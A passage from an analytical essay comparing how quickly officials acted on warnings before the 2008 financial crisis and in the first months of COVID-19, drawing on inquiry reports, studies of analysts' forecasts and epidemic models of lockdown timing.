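The earliest warnings concerned lenders who exploited their customers. Edward Gramlich was a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that in about 2000 he had privately urged the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the consumer-lending companies that banking groups owned. The Fed did not routinely inspect these companies, which included several large subprime lenders. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. Greenspan told the newspaper that policing so many lenders would have taken a huge effort, might have uncovered little and could have reduced the supply of subprime credit.

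Gramlich's account, like McCone's list of his warnings about Cuba, dates from after the event. But there is evidence from the time that federal officials knew about the abuses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited a report on predatory lending that the Treasury and the housing department published on 1 June 2000, and a speech Gramlich gave on the subject in January 2002.

The Fed also had the power to act, because a 1994 law let it ban unfair or deceptive mortgage terms for every lender in the country, including non-banks. In December 2001 it made minimal changes to its rules for a narrow set of high-cost loans. In the blog post *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, Calculated Risk (2011) recalled that regulators he called in 2005 were very concerned, and that one described Greenspan as "throwing his body in front of all efforts to tighten standards". This is weak evidence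 because the remark was anonymous and recalled six years later, though it fits Gramlich's account.

Gramlich worried that families would lose their homes. He did not predict that banks would fail, and he had little reason to in 2000 because subprime loans were still a niche product.

The next warning came in September 2004, when Chris Swecker, the FBI's head of criminal investigations, told reporters that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mortgage Fraud Surges Since 2001, FBI Reports* (2004), banks and mortgage companies had filed more than 12,100 reports of suspicious activity in nine months, compared with 4,220 in 2001, and the FBI had 533 open investigations, up from 102. Swecker compared the possible damage to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American lenders failed. He added that the FBI thought it could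 prevent a repeat, according to a later Los Angeles Times article, *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*. A year later one of his colleagues told a convention of estate agents that mortgage fraud was "a crisis in the making", according to Inman (2005), a property news service.

The FBI's staffing did not match this warning. The bureau had about 200 agents on mortgage fraud once the crisis was under way, compared with about 1,000 during the savings and loan crisis, according to the ABA Journal's *FBI Foresaw Massive Mortgage Fraud, But Did Little to Forestall It*. Swecker was right about fraud and the scale of possible losses. But he was describing crime, and most of the later losses came from loans that went bad because house prices fell, which honest borrowers could not have prevented.

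### House prices and the financial system, 2005

Robert Shiller of Yale University was one of two economists who gave broader warnings in 2005. Early that year he published a second edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, with a new chapter on housing. He had compiled American house prices back to 1890 and, after adjusting for inflation, found no earlier boom comparable to the current one. He expected large falls, though he did not claim to know when. He also warned that a wave of personal bankruptcies could bring down financial institutions and cause a worldwide recession. However, his evidence was about prices, and he did not trace how losses on houses would spread from one bank to another. Other experts disagreed about the prices, including two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had concluded in 2004 that there was no bubble.

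On 27 August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to an audience that included Greenspan. Rajan argued that fund managers and bankers earned large bonuses in good years and lost little in bad ones, so they had reason to take risks that paid a steady income but occasionally caused enormous losses. He thought banks had kept some of the most dangerous risks, although they seemed to have sold their risks to others. He warned that if banks suffered losses and no longer trusted one another, lending between them could stop and a full-blown crisis could follow. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided.

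Rajan described the panic of 2008 quite closely but did not identify subprime mortgages as the cause. Shiller identified the housing boom but said little about how banks borrowed. In 2005, an official would have had to combine their arguments to foresee the whole crisis.

### The failures of 2007

In February 2007 the British bank HSBC announced unexpectedly large losses on American subprime loans, and on 2 April New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy. These events were stronger evidence than any forecast, since the loans were now visibly failing, but they did not show how much the big banks stood to lose. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Fed, had told Congress on 28 March that the damage seemed "likely to be contained".

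Bernanke and Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, gave similar assurances throughout the summer, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In June two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed because of their subprime investments. Fed officials concluded that the funds were "relatively unique", although many other funds had taken the same risks. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Banks across Europe and the United States immediately became reluctant to lend to one another.

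### From mortgage rules to capital injections

Regulators issued non-binding guidance on risky mortgages in October 2006 and June 2007. The most direct response to the early warnings, and one of the slowest, came on 14 July 2008, when the Fed used powers it had held since 1994 to require every lender to check that borrowers of higher-priced mortgages could afford the payments. By the time the Fed issued these rules, investors had all but stopped buying new subprime loans, so the risky lending had largely ended. The rules took effect in October 2009.

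Central banks acted much faster when the problem was a shortage of cash. On 9 August 2007 the European Central Bank lent banks about €95 billion within hours, and the Fed supplied $24 billion. The Fed made emergency loans cheaper on 17 August, cut its main interest rate in September and began auctioning loans to banks in December. Like the military alerts abroad in 2001, these measures were standard tools or variations on them, and officials could use them without asking permission.

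More cash helped banks that were short of money for a few weeks, but it could not help a firm whose assets were worth less than its debts. In March 2008 lenders deserted Bear Stearns. On 14 March the Fed lent it money through another bank, JPMorgan Chase, and two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy it with about $30 billion of support from the Fed. The Fed also opened its lending to the other investment banks. Six months of relative calm followed, and then the rescues came one after another:

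- 7 September 2008: The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed nearly half of American mortgages.
- 15 September: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy after the government fails to find a buyer.
- 16 September: The Fed agrees to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities for banks around the world.
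- 19 September: The Treasury guarantees money-market funds, from which savers had begun to flee.
- 20 September: The Treasury asks Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets.
- 29 September: The House of Representatives rejects the bill by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunge.
- 1 October: The Senate passes a revised bill by 74 votes to 25.
- 3 October: The House passes it by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signs it the same day.
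- 14 October: The Treasury announces that it will spend up to $250 billion of the money on shares in banks, half of it in nine large ones.

The bailout law passed 13 days after the government proposed it, even though the first version was voted down and had to be revised. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought the government had added to the panic by treating firms inconsistently. The government had rescued Bear Stearns, taken over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman fail and then saved AIG, so nobody could predict which firm it would save next. Officials also lacked important information. The Treasury did not understand how weak Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were until August 2008. That month, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what would happen to Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts if the firm failed.

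### Legal limits on an earlier rescue

Officials had far more legal power to prevent the crisis than to end it. The Fed could set standards for mortgages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the investment banks hold more capital. But once a large investment bank or insurer was failing, officials had few options. The Fed could lend to it in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only against adequate security, and could not give it capital. A federal agency could take over a failing deposit bank and wind it down in an orderly way, but no agency could do this for Lehman or AIG. The Treasury needed a vote in Congress to buy shares in banks.

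Bernanke and Paulson later said that these limits had prevented them from saving Lehman because it did not have enough good collateral for the loan it needed. The economist Laurence Ball disputed this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He reconstructed Lehman's finances and concluded that it did have enough collateral, and he found no evidence that officials had examined the question at the time. If he is right, officials could have lent Lehman what it needed and chose not to, although the limits on giving it capital were real.

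Officials could also have asked Congress for more power sooner. In April 2008, a month after the rescue of Bear Stearns, Treasury staff wrote "Break the Glass", a plan for the government to buy $500 billion of mortgage securities from banks. The Treasury kept the plan in reserve because its officials did not believe Congress would approve it before a crisis. The House vote of 29 September suggests they were right, since the House rejected the bailout even two weeks after Lehman failed. But when Paulson asked Congress for powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 13 July, he had them 17 days later. Congress was willing to act before the worst had happened, at least when two particular companies were visibly in trouble.

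### Whether the crisis was avoidable

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009, with six Democrats and four Republicans (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2011). The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings (RTTNews). In January 2011 its six Democrats concluded that the crisis "was avoidable" and called the Fed's failure to set prudent lending standards the prime example of official inaction. They also rejected the claim that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, writing that "alarm bells were clanging" in financial firms, regulators' offices and neighbourhoods across the country (quoted in The Independent, *Bankers, politicians and the people blamed for credit crisis*).

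All four Republicans dissented, but not all for the same reasons. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas called the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis "too simplistic". They saw many interacting causes and pointed out that several European countries with different rules also had housing booms and failing banks. Greenspan also took an international view. In *Testimony of Alan Greenspan* (2010), he agreed that securitised subprime mortgages had set off the crisis, but traced its roots to the end of the Cold War.

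Peter Wallison argued in a separate dissent that the biggest problem was too much government intervention, according to R Street (2016), a free-market think tank. He mainly meant policies that encouraged lending to people with weak credit, partly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that these two companies contributed to the crisis but mostly followed Wall Street into risky mortgages.

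The dissents bear more on which actions would have helped than on whether anyone gave a warning. If the main cause was a worldwide surge in cheap credit, stricter American mortgage rules would have reduced the damage but not prevented a crisis. If Wallison was right, the government should have changed its own housing policy first. No experiment can settle the question, and the majority's confidence that the crisis was avoidable comes partly from hindsight. The majority's narrower claim, that the Fed had the power to restrain bad lending and did not use it, is much easier to defend.

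### What analysts expected in 2005

Two studies tried to get around hindsight by examining what people in the mortgage business believed before the crash. In the first, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, divided the rise in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Investors could have gone wrong by underestimating either one.

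To test the first term, the researchers took the position of an analyst at the start of 2005. They built standard statistical models of default from data up to 2004, then gave the models the house prices that actually followed. One set of models used Massachusetts home ownership records. By the end of 2007, about 9.2 per cent of the state's subprime buyers from 2004 had lost their homes to foreclosure. A model built only on data from 2000 to 2004 accounted for almost 85 per cent of those foreclosures, and for a little over 60 per cent of foreclosures among the buyers of 2005. An analyst who knew what prices would do could therefore have predicted most of the foreclosures, even with data only from years when prices were rising.

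The researchers then read what analysts at five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006. On 15 August 2005 one bank published five scenarios for house prices and estimated the probability of each:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% |
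| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

The analysts calculated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17.1 per cent of its value in the meltdown scenario. House prices fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 the market implied losses of 17 to 22 per cent on such pools. The analysts had estimated almost exactly how much a fall in house prices would reduce the value of the pools, but they considered such a fall so unlikely that they did not discuss its consequences.

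Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that a national fall in house prices "appears remote", because prices had not fallen nationally in any year since at least 1972. They also noted that investors could suffer badly if rating agencies downgraded the safest securities, even without a default. This was close to what happened in August 2007, but it was a brief remark in a longer report. Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that connected all the parts of the crisis. In *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan drew attention to a similar set of forecasts that Lehman Brothers made in 2005. He concluded that excessive optimism about house prices explained the crisis better than an "inside job".

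Deborah Lucas, an economist who commented on the study, accepted the statistical results but disputed the interpretation of the reports. She argued that banks publish research to help sell securities, so publishing a high estimated probability of a crash would have amounted to advising investors not to buy. She thought many investors knew that large losses were possible and took the risk deliberately. Calomiris (2008) also blamed incentives, specifically a conflict of interest between asset managers and the clients whose money they invested.

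### What securitisation managers did with their own homes

People have less reason to mislead anyone when they buy their own homes. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) quoted the inquiry's line about alarm bells and tested it against property records. They drew 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law and were matched to the managers by age and location. If the managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

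In 2005, the managers who already owned a home bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 owners, compared with 7.0 for the stock analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was 6.8 purchases per 100 owners and was statistically significant, while the gap with the lawyers was not. The gap with the analysts was larger in southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than in New York. The managers were also no more likely than the others to sell before the peak. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' returns from buying and selling, measured against keeping the homes they started with, were 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts' returns on the same measure.

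Bonuses might explain some of the purchases. The average income of managers who bought a home rose by 37 per cent from the years before the boom to the boom itself, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. Managers who expected the bonuses to stop would have bought cautiously for their income, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing through those.

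Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy". One of its examples was the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund famous for betting against mortgage securities, who had bought a mansion. Rich people buy houses to live in, so a purchase does not prove optimism. This is a good objection for any individual, but it does not explain why the managers bought more than stock analysts with higher average incomes. The study is fairly strong evidence that most of the managers did not expect a crash. It is weaker evidence of what they thought of subprime loans in particular, since they were not subprime borrowers.

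The two studies make the officials' optimism easier to understand, because many people with better information and their own money at stake were optimistic too. But while a 5 per cent chance of heavy losses may not stop an investor from buying a bond with a good return, it is a high probability for a disaster that could spread through the whole banking system. That was a good reason for regulators to find out how much capital the banks had and how they borrowed.

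### Counting from 2000, 2005 and 2007

The bailout law is the best candidate for decisive action because it gave the Treasury enough money to support the whole banking system. The Fed's earlier loans relieved shortages of cash, and the rescues before October each dealt with particular companies or markets. But American share prices fell by about 18 per cent in the week after Bush signed the law, and the panic eased only after the Treasury began to put capital into banks. Counting to 14 October, when the Treasury announced that plan, would add 11 days to every total.

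| Possible start | What had happened | Time to Lehman's bankruptcy | Time to the law of 3 October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Gramlich proposes to examine subprime lenders | About 8 years | About 8 years |
| September 2004 | FBI warns of a fraud epidemic | 4 years | 4 years |
| 27 August 2005 | Rajan warns of a banking crisis | 1,115 days | 1,133 days |
| 2 April 2007 | New Century files for bankruptcy | 532 days | 550 days |
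| 9 August 2007 | Credit markets seize up | 403 days | 421 days |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman files for bankruptcy | 0 days | 18 days |

Lehman's failure was the trigger. The trigger could arguably be dated to 9 August 2007, since central banks plainly knew that day that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was a shortage of cash rather than capital. Even in March 2008, days before Bear Stearns collapsed, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks.

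Gramlich's proposal passes all four tests of a credible warning. He was an expert with access to the facts, the abuses were well documented, he spoke to the chairman of the Fed, and the Fed could have sent in examiners. But he warned of harm to borrowers, so the eight years measure how long the Fed took to deal with bad lending rather than with a threat to the banks. It is also uncertain how much it would have helped to introduce rules sooner. Gerardi and colleagues found that looser lending standards explained only part of the rise in defaults, though they took no position on whether easy loans had pushed up house prices.

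August 2005 is a fairer date from which to measure the government's response to the banking crisis. By the end of that month, Shiller had published his evidence on house prices, a large bank had calculated the losses from a fall in them, and Rajan had explained to the world's central bankers how losses could stop banks from lending to one another. Rajan's warning was weakest on what to do, because his main proposal was to change how financial firms paid their managers, which the Fed could not do quickly. But it also implied some inexpensive and feasible steps, such as testing whether large banks could survive a fall in house prices. The government took 37 months from that date to act decisively, and did so 18 days after Lehman failed.

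## The first months of COVID-19

Officials had less than three months to act on the first reports of COVID-19, compared with more than three years for the broad warnings about banks and house prices. China announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and the United Kingdom went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. Infections doubled every few days during part of that time, so even a week's delay could lead to thousands more deaths.

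COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus related to those that cause SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, which doctors first identified in 2012. Two official inquiries have examined how governments responded to COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported in May 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published its report on political decisions in November 2025.

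### From the first notice to the WHO's declaration

The WHO's office in China found the 31 December notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). At that point there were 27 known patients, most of them stallholders at a seafood market. Chinese scientists isolated the virus on 7 January and had sequenced its genome by 10 January, according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. On 11 January, a member of an expert team from Beijing announced that the spread was under control, and Wuhan's health commission reported no evidence that the virus passed from person to person. On 21 January, the WHO said there was such evidence.

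The WHO's strongest formal warning at the time was declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". Its emergency committee met on 22 January but did not recommend a declaration. China sealed off Wuhan the next day, and on 24 January *The Lancet* described the first 41 patients admitted to hospital, six of whom had died. The WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. Tandon reported in *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, that the Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting, eight days earlier.

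Those eight days mattered less than the seven weeks that followed. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* quotes the Panel's interim conclusion that any country with a likely case should have started containment measures immediately. Most governments waited until case numbers rose steeply. According to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021), the Panel thought governments had not understood that the declaration was the "loudest possible alarm" the WHO could sound. In its final report, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and asked why the declaration had not led to more action.

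Governments may have delayed partly because the WHO's declaration of an international health emergency did not oblige them to take any particular action. The WHO had also made five such declarations since 2009, for swine flu, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola, and none had led to a national lockdown in Europe. This gave officials some reason to expect, wrongly, that the sixth would pass in the same way.

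### What British officials knew in January

Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded an alert about the Wuhan outbreak to his superior, Chris Whitty, at 11.15am on 3 January, according to Storyfa's *The email that alerted the UK's top scientists to Covid*. He also emailed Peter Horby, the Oxford professor who chaired the government's advisory group on new viruses, and asked him to report any "whispers" from his academic contacts in China. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces the email to Horby.

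Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2023 that a report from Wuhan's health authority had greatly alarmed him on about 8 January 2020. He thought it contained evidence that a pandemic was under way, and he took his concerns to Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, also became seriously concerned during January, but Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, did not think there was enough evidence to act on, according to openDemocracy's *Jonathan Van-Tam was ‘seriously concerned’ by Covid threat in January 2020*.

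Whitty's argument was reasonable in the first half of January, when China was reporting a few dozen patients and no clear spread between people, but it was much weaker by the end of the month. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, convened a precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 22 January, according to the Inquiry's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). By then the virus was plainly spreading between people. Britain confirmed its first two cases on 31 January.

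### February and March in Britain

British ministers and officials discussed the virus throughout February but did little to prepare for a large outbreak. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. Hallett, like the Independent Panel, called February "a lost month", according to Daily Times' *Early Covid-19 lockdown could have saved 23,000 lives in England* (2025).

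The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* gives several reasons for the lack of urgency. The health department gave misleading assurances, and many people in government believed that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic. The country also had too little testing capacity to reveal how far the virus had already spread, which prolonged the recognition lag.

British pandemic plans centred on influenza, which is very hard to contain once it is spreading. Anthony Costello, a former WHO director, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the country's experts treated COVID-19 too as something they could slow but not stop. According to his evidence, summarised in NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 2 week 3*, the government asked its modellers only about slowing the spread, and they did not model large-scale testing, tracing and isolation or study what East Asian countries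 were doing.

Some of the delay was deliberate. One concern was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions imposed too soon. Hallett found that nobody was clearly accountable for that advice. Balancing such concerns was outside SAGE's role, which was to advise on science and not to set policy. The Inquiry thought SAGE's advice was good but less effective than it might have been, partly because ministers never clearly stated their aims.

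The main events of March came quickly:

- 5 March: The first person with COVID-19 dies in England.
- 9 March: Italy imposes a national lockdown.
- 12 March: The British government tells people with a fever or a new cough to isolate themselves, and stops testing those with mild symptoms.
- 13 March: It is clear to officials that there are several times as many cases as they had estimated, and that merely slowing the spread could overwhelm hospitals.
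- 16 March: The government advises everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member has symptoms.
- 23 March: Johnson orders people to stay at home.

The finding of 13 March was the trigger. Deaths in Italy had already shown how deadly the virus could be, but until then British officials could believe that they were weeks behind Italy and had time to slow the epidemic without a lockdown. They ordered one 10 days later. The restrictions on leaving home became legally enforceable only on 26 March, so a strict count would add three days. Pubs and restaurants had been legally required to close since 21 March.

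| Possible start (2020) | What had happened | Days to 13 March | Days to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Van-Tam forwards the alert to Whitty | 70 | 80 |
| 8 January | Woolhouse reads the report from Wuhan | 65 | 75 |
| 22 January | SAGE meets for the first time | 51 | 61 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | 43 | 53 |
| 13 March | Officials learn the scale of the outbreak | 0 | 10 |

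The email of 3 January came from an expert and reached the right person, but the evidence behind it supported little more than keeping watch. By 30 January the WHO had warned every government, based on confirmed spread in several countries. That warning justified buying protective equipment, expanding testing and planning for a lockdown, all of which were feasible and cheap compared with what followed, though it did not justify closing shops in Britain, where there were hardly any known cases. The British delay is therefore most fairly measured from 30 January, which makes it 53 days, 43 of them before the trigger.

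### Emergency declarations in the United States

American officials also heard about the outbreak in the first days of January, when the head of China's disease control agency spoke to his American counterpart. On 31 January, the day after the WHO's declaration, the US health secretary declared a public health emergency, and President Trump barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. The travel ban was binding, but the virus still arrived by other routes, including from Europe. The first test kits that the federal disease control agency sent to local laboratories were faulty, so for most of February few Americans could get a test.

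Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, 43 days after the WHO's declaration of 30 January, and released up to $50 billion in aid. On 27 March he signed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion. The act was decisive for the economy, but neither measure required anyone to stay at home. The power to order that lies mainly with the states, and California was the first to use it statewide, on 19 March. The American delay was about as long as the British one, at 43, 49 or 57 days depending on which of the three measures counts as decisive.

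### The cost of a week's delay

If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. If they then fall at the same rate whenever the measures start, the number on every later day and the total number of people infected after that point are also about five times as high. Acting a week earlier would therefore prevent about 80 per cent of infections.

English data come close to this pattern. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, looked for changes in the growth of confirmed cases between 3 March and 1 June 2020. They used only tests of hospital patients, others with a clinical need and health workers, because the rules for those tests changed little during the period. They allowed up to 21 days for each measure to show up in the figures, and found three phases:

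| Phase | Daily cases multiplied each day by | Approximate time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measures took effect | 1.21 | Doubled in 3.6 days |
| Under the voluntary measures | 1.06 | Doubled in 12 days |
| Under lockdown | 0.96 | Halved in 17 days |

The researchers then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both sets of measures introduced a week earlier, and found 74 per cent fewer cases by 1 June. The formula gives the same result, because at a growth factor of 1.21 a day cases multiply by about 3.8 in a week, so removing a week of growth leaves 26 per cent of them. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 93 per cent of cases, which also matches the formula.

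The table also shows why waiting did little to shorten people's time under restrictions. Cases rose much faster before the measures than they fell during the lockdown, so undoing a week of uncontrolled growth took more than a month of lockdown. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if lockdown had started a week earlier, cases would have fallen to their 1 June level after 35 days instead of 69.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

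The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave a lower figure, estimating that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from the epidemic model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) and from evidence that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who co-wrote the paper, gave to the Inquiry.

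Their model divides the population into people who can catch the virus, people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered. It also tracks patients through hospital and treats care homes separately. The researchers fitted the model to each of England's seven health service regions, using records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood samples. They estimated that each infected person passed the virus to 2.8 others on average at the start of the epidemic. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1, and they estimated that it had fallen to 0.68 outside care homes by the middle of the lockdown.

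They then changed the date of the lockdown and ran the model again:

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | Not applicable |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Care homes are probably an important reason why deaths fall by only about half in this model. Infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, because staff and residents could not avoid close contact, and care homes accounted for an estimated 28 per cent of deaths by 1 August. If the number of care home deaths had stayed the same while all other deaths fell by 74 per cent, as cases do in Arnold and colleagues' simulations, total deaths would have fallen by 53 per cent. This is only a rough check, since an earlier lockdown would have kept the virus out of some homes. Arnold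 and colleagues reached a higher estimate, about 34,000 deaths avoided, by assuming that deaths in all settings would fall in proportion to cases. They warned that this was less certain than their estimate of about 21,000 for hospitals alone.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman published a similar study of the United States in 2020, using a model of transmission within and between counties. According to Arnold and colleagues, they estimated that the same measures one week earlier would have prevented 57 per cent of reported infections and 54 per cent of reported deaths by 3 May, and that two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent of both. Acting one week earlier would therefore have left 43 per cent of the infections, and acting a further week earlier would have reduced that remainder to about a quarter. The second week may have had the larger proportional effect because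 infections were growing faster in early March, before many Americans began to keep their distance voluntarily.

### Objections to the models

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, criticised the Inquiry for writing in its executive summary that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* said this overstated the certainty of an estimate that depended on unavoidable assumptions. The credible interval alone implies that the number of deaths avoided could have been between about 10,000 and 33,000.

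The regulator also objected that the figure didn't measure the scenario the Inquiry had described, which was a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March in place of the voluntary measures. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that both the voluntary measures and the lockdown began a week earlier in the model, so people started keeping their distance on about 9 March. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, cases multiplied by 3.8 in a week before any measures and by 1.5 in a week under the voluntary measures. A lockdown on 16 March would therefore have started with about a third fewer cases than the real one, rather than the three-quarters fewer that result from moving both sets of measures. It would still have saved many lives, but probably fewer than 23,000.

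Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" had been "too definitive". He kept the finding because Hallett had based it on all the evidence, not on one model. He did not think Ferguson's clarification changed the position. The clarification does affect which action, on which date, would have saved the 23,000, though Connah was right that the argument for acting sooner does not depend on the exact number.

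Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, went further, arguing that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that the model mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary caution (Johnston 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Both objections are reasonable. The two academics also claimed that the modelling had not been peer reviewed, but Knock and colleagues published it in the journal *Science Translational Medicine*.

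The most important dispute is over how much the law added to voluntary caution. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, used the dates of deaths to estimate when people had been infected, and concluded that infections were probably falling before 23 March. Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdown reliably brought the epidemic under control. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that public statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and play down the risks of the response. If Wood is right about the timing, earlier advice might have achieved most of what an earlier lockdown would have, with less harm. In either case, the delay before 16 March did serious harm.

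Some critics doubt that timing mattered. UnHerd (2025), an online magazine, cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and a study in *Health Economics* that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. These studies have the advantage of using real outcomes instead of simulated ones. But governments often imposed lockdowns because their outbreaks were getting worse, which can make an effective measure look useless when countries are compared. Countries and regions can also be at different stages of an epidemic on the same date. London's epidemic began about two weeks before most of the rest of England's, so a single national lockdown date came later in London's epidemic than in those of other regions.

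### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan responded on 31 December, the day of the first notice, when its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. On 20 January, the day before its first confirmed case, the government activated a central command for the epidemic, and four days later it banned the export of face masks. By 12 March, Taiwan had about 50 of the 125,260 confirmed cases worldwide (Su and Han, 2020, *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*).

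South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January. A week later, health officials met with companies that could make tests and promised them rapid approval. Officials approved the first test on 4 February. But the virus spread through a church congregation in the city of Daegu, and confirmed cases rose from 31 on 18 February to more than 5,000 two weeks later. The government brought that outbreak under control through mass testing and contact tracing, without a national lockdown. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea fewer than a thousand, while the United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000.

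The usual explanation for the quick responses of Taiwan and South Korea is their experience with earlier outbreaks. After a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, Taiwan built the command system it used in 2020. In South Korea, a single traveller with MERS set off an outbreak in 2015 that infected 186 people and killed 38. The country then changed its laws so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency and trace contacts through phone and bank card records. Officials in both places could therefore respond to an uncertain warning with steps they had already planned, much as American commanders abroad could raise their level of protection in the summer of 2001.

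Experience of SARS explains other countries' responses less well. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and a public inquiry drew detailed lessons from it, but Canada recorded more than 15,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. China had by far the most SARS cases, yet its officials played down person-to-person spread in early January 2020. New Zealand had no real experience of SARS and acted later than Taiwan, but it closed its border and locked down in March, when it had few cases, and recorded about 25 deaths that year.

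Experience of earlier outbreaks was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast response. It seems to have helped where governments had turned it into laws, staff and equipment, and where their plans suited the new disease. Britain's experience of the 2009 swine flu pandemic reinforced its plans for influenza, a different disease. Geography also helped Taiwan, which is an island, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed, but it cannot be the whole explanation because Britain is an island too.

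### The second wave in England

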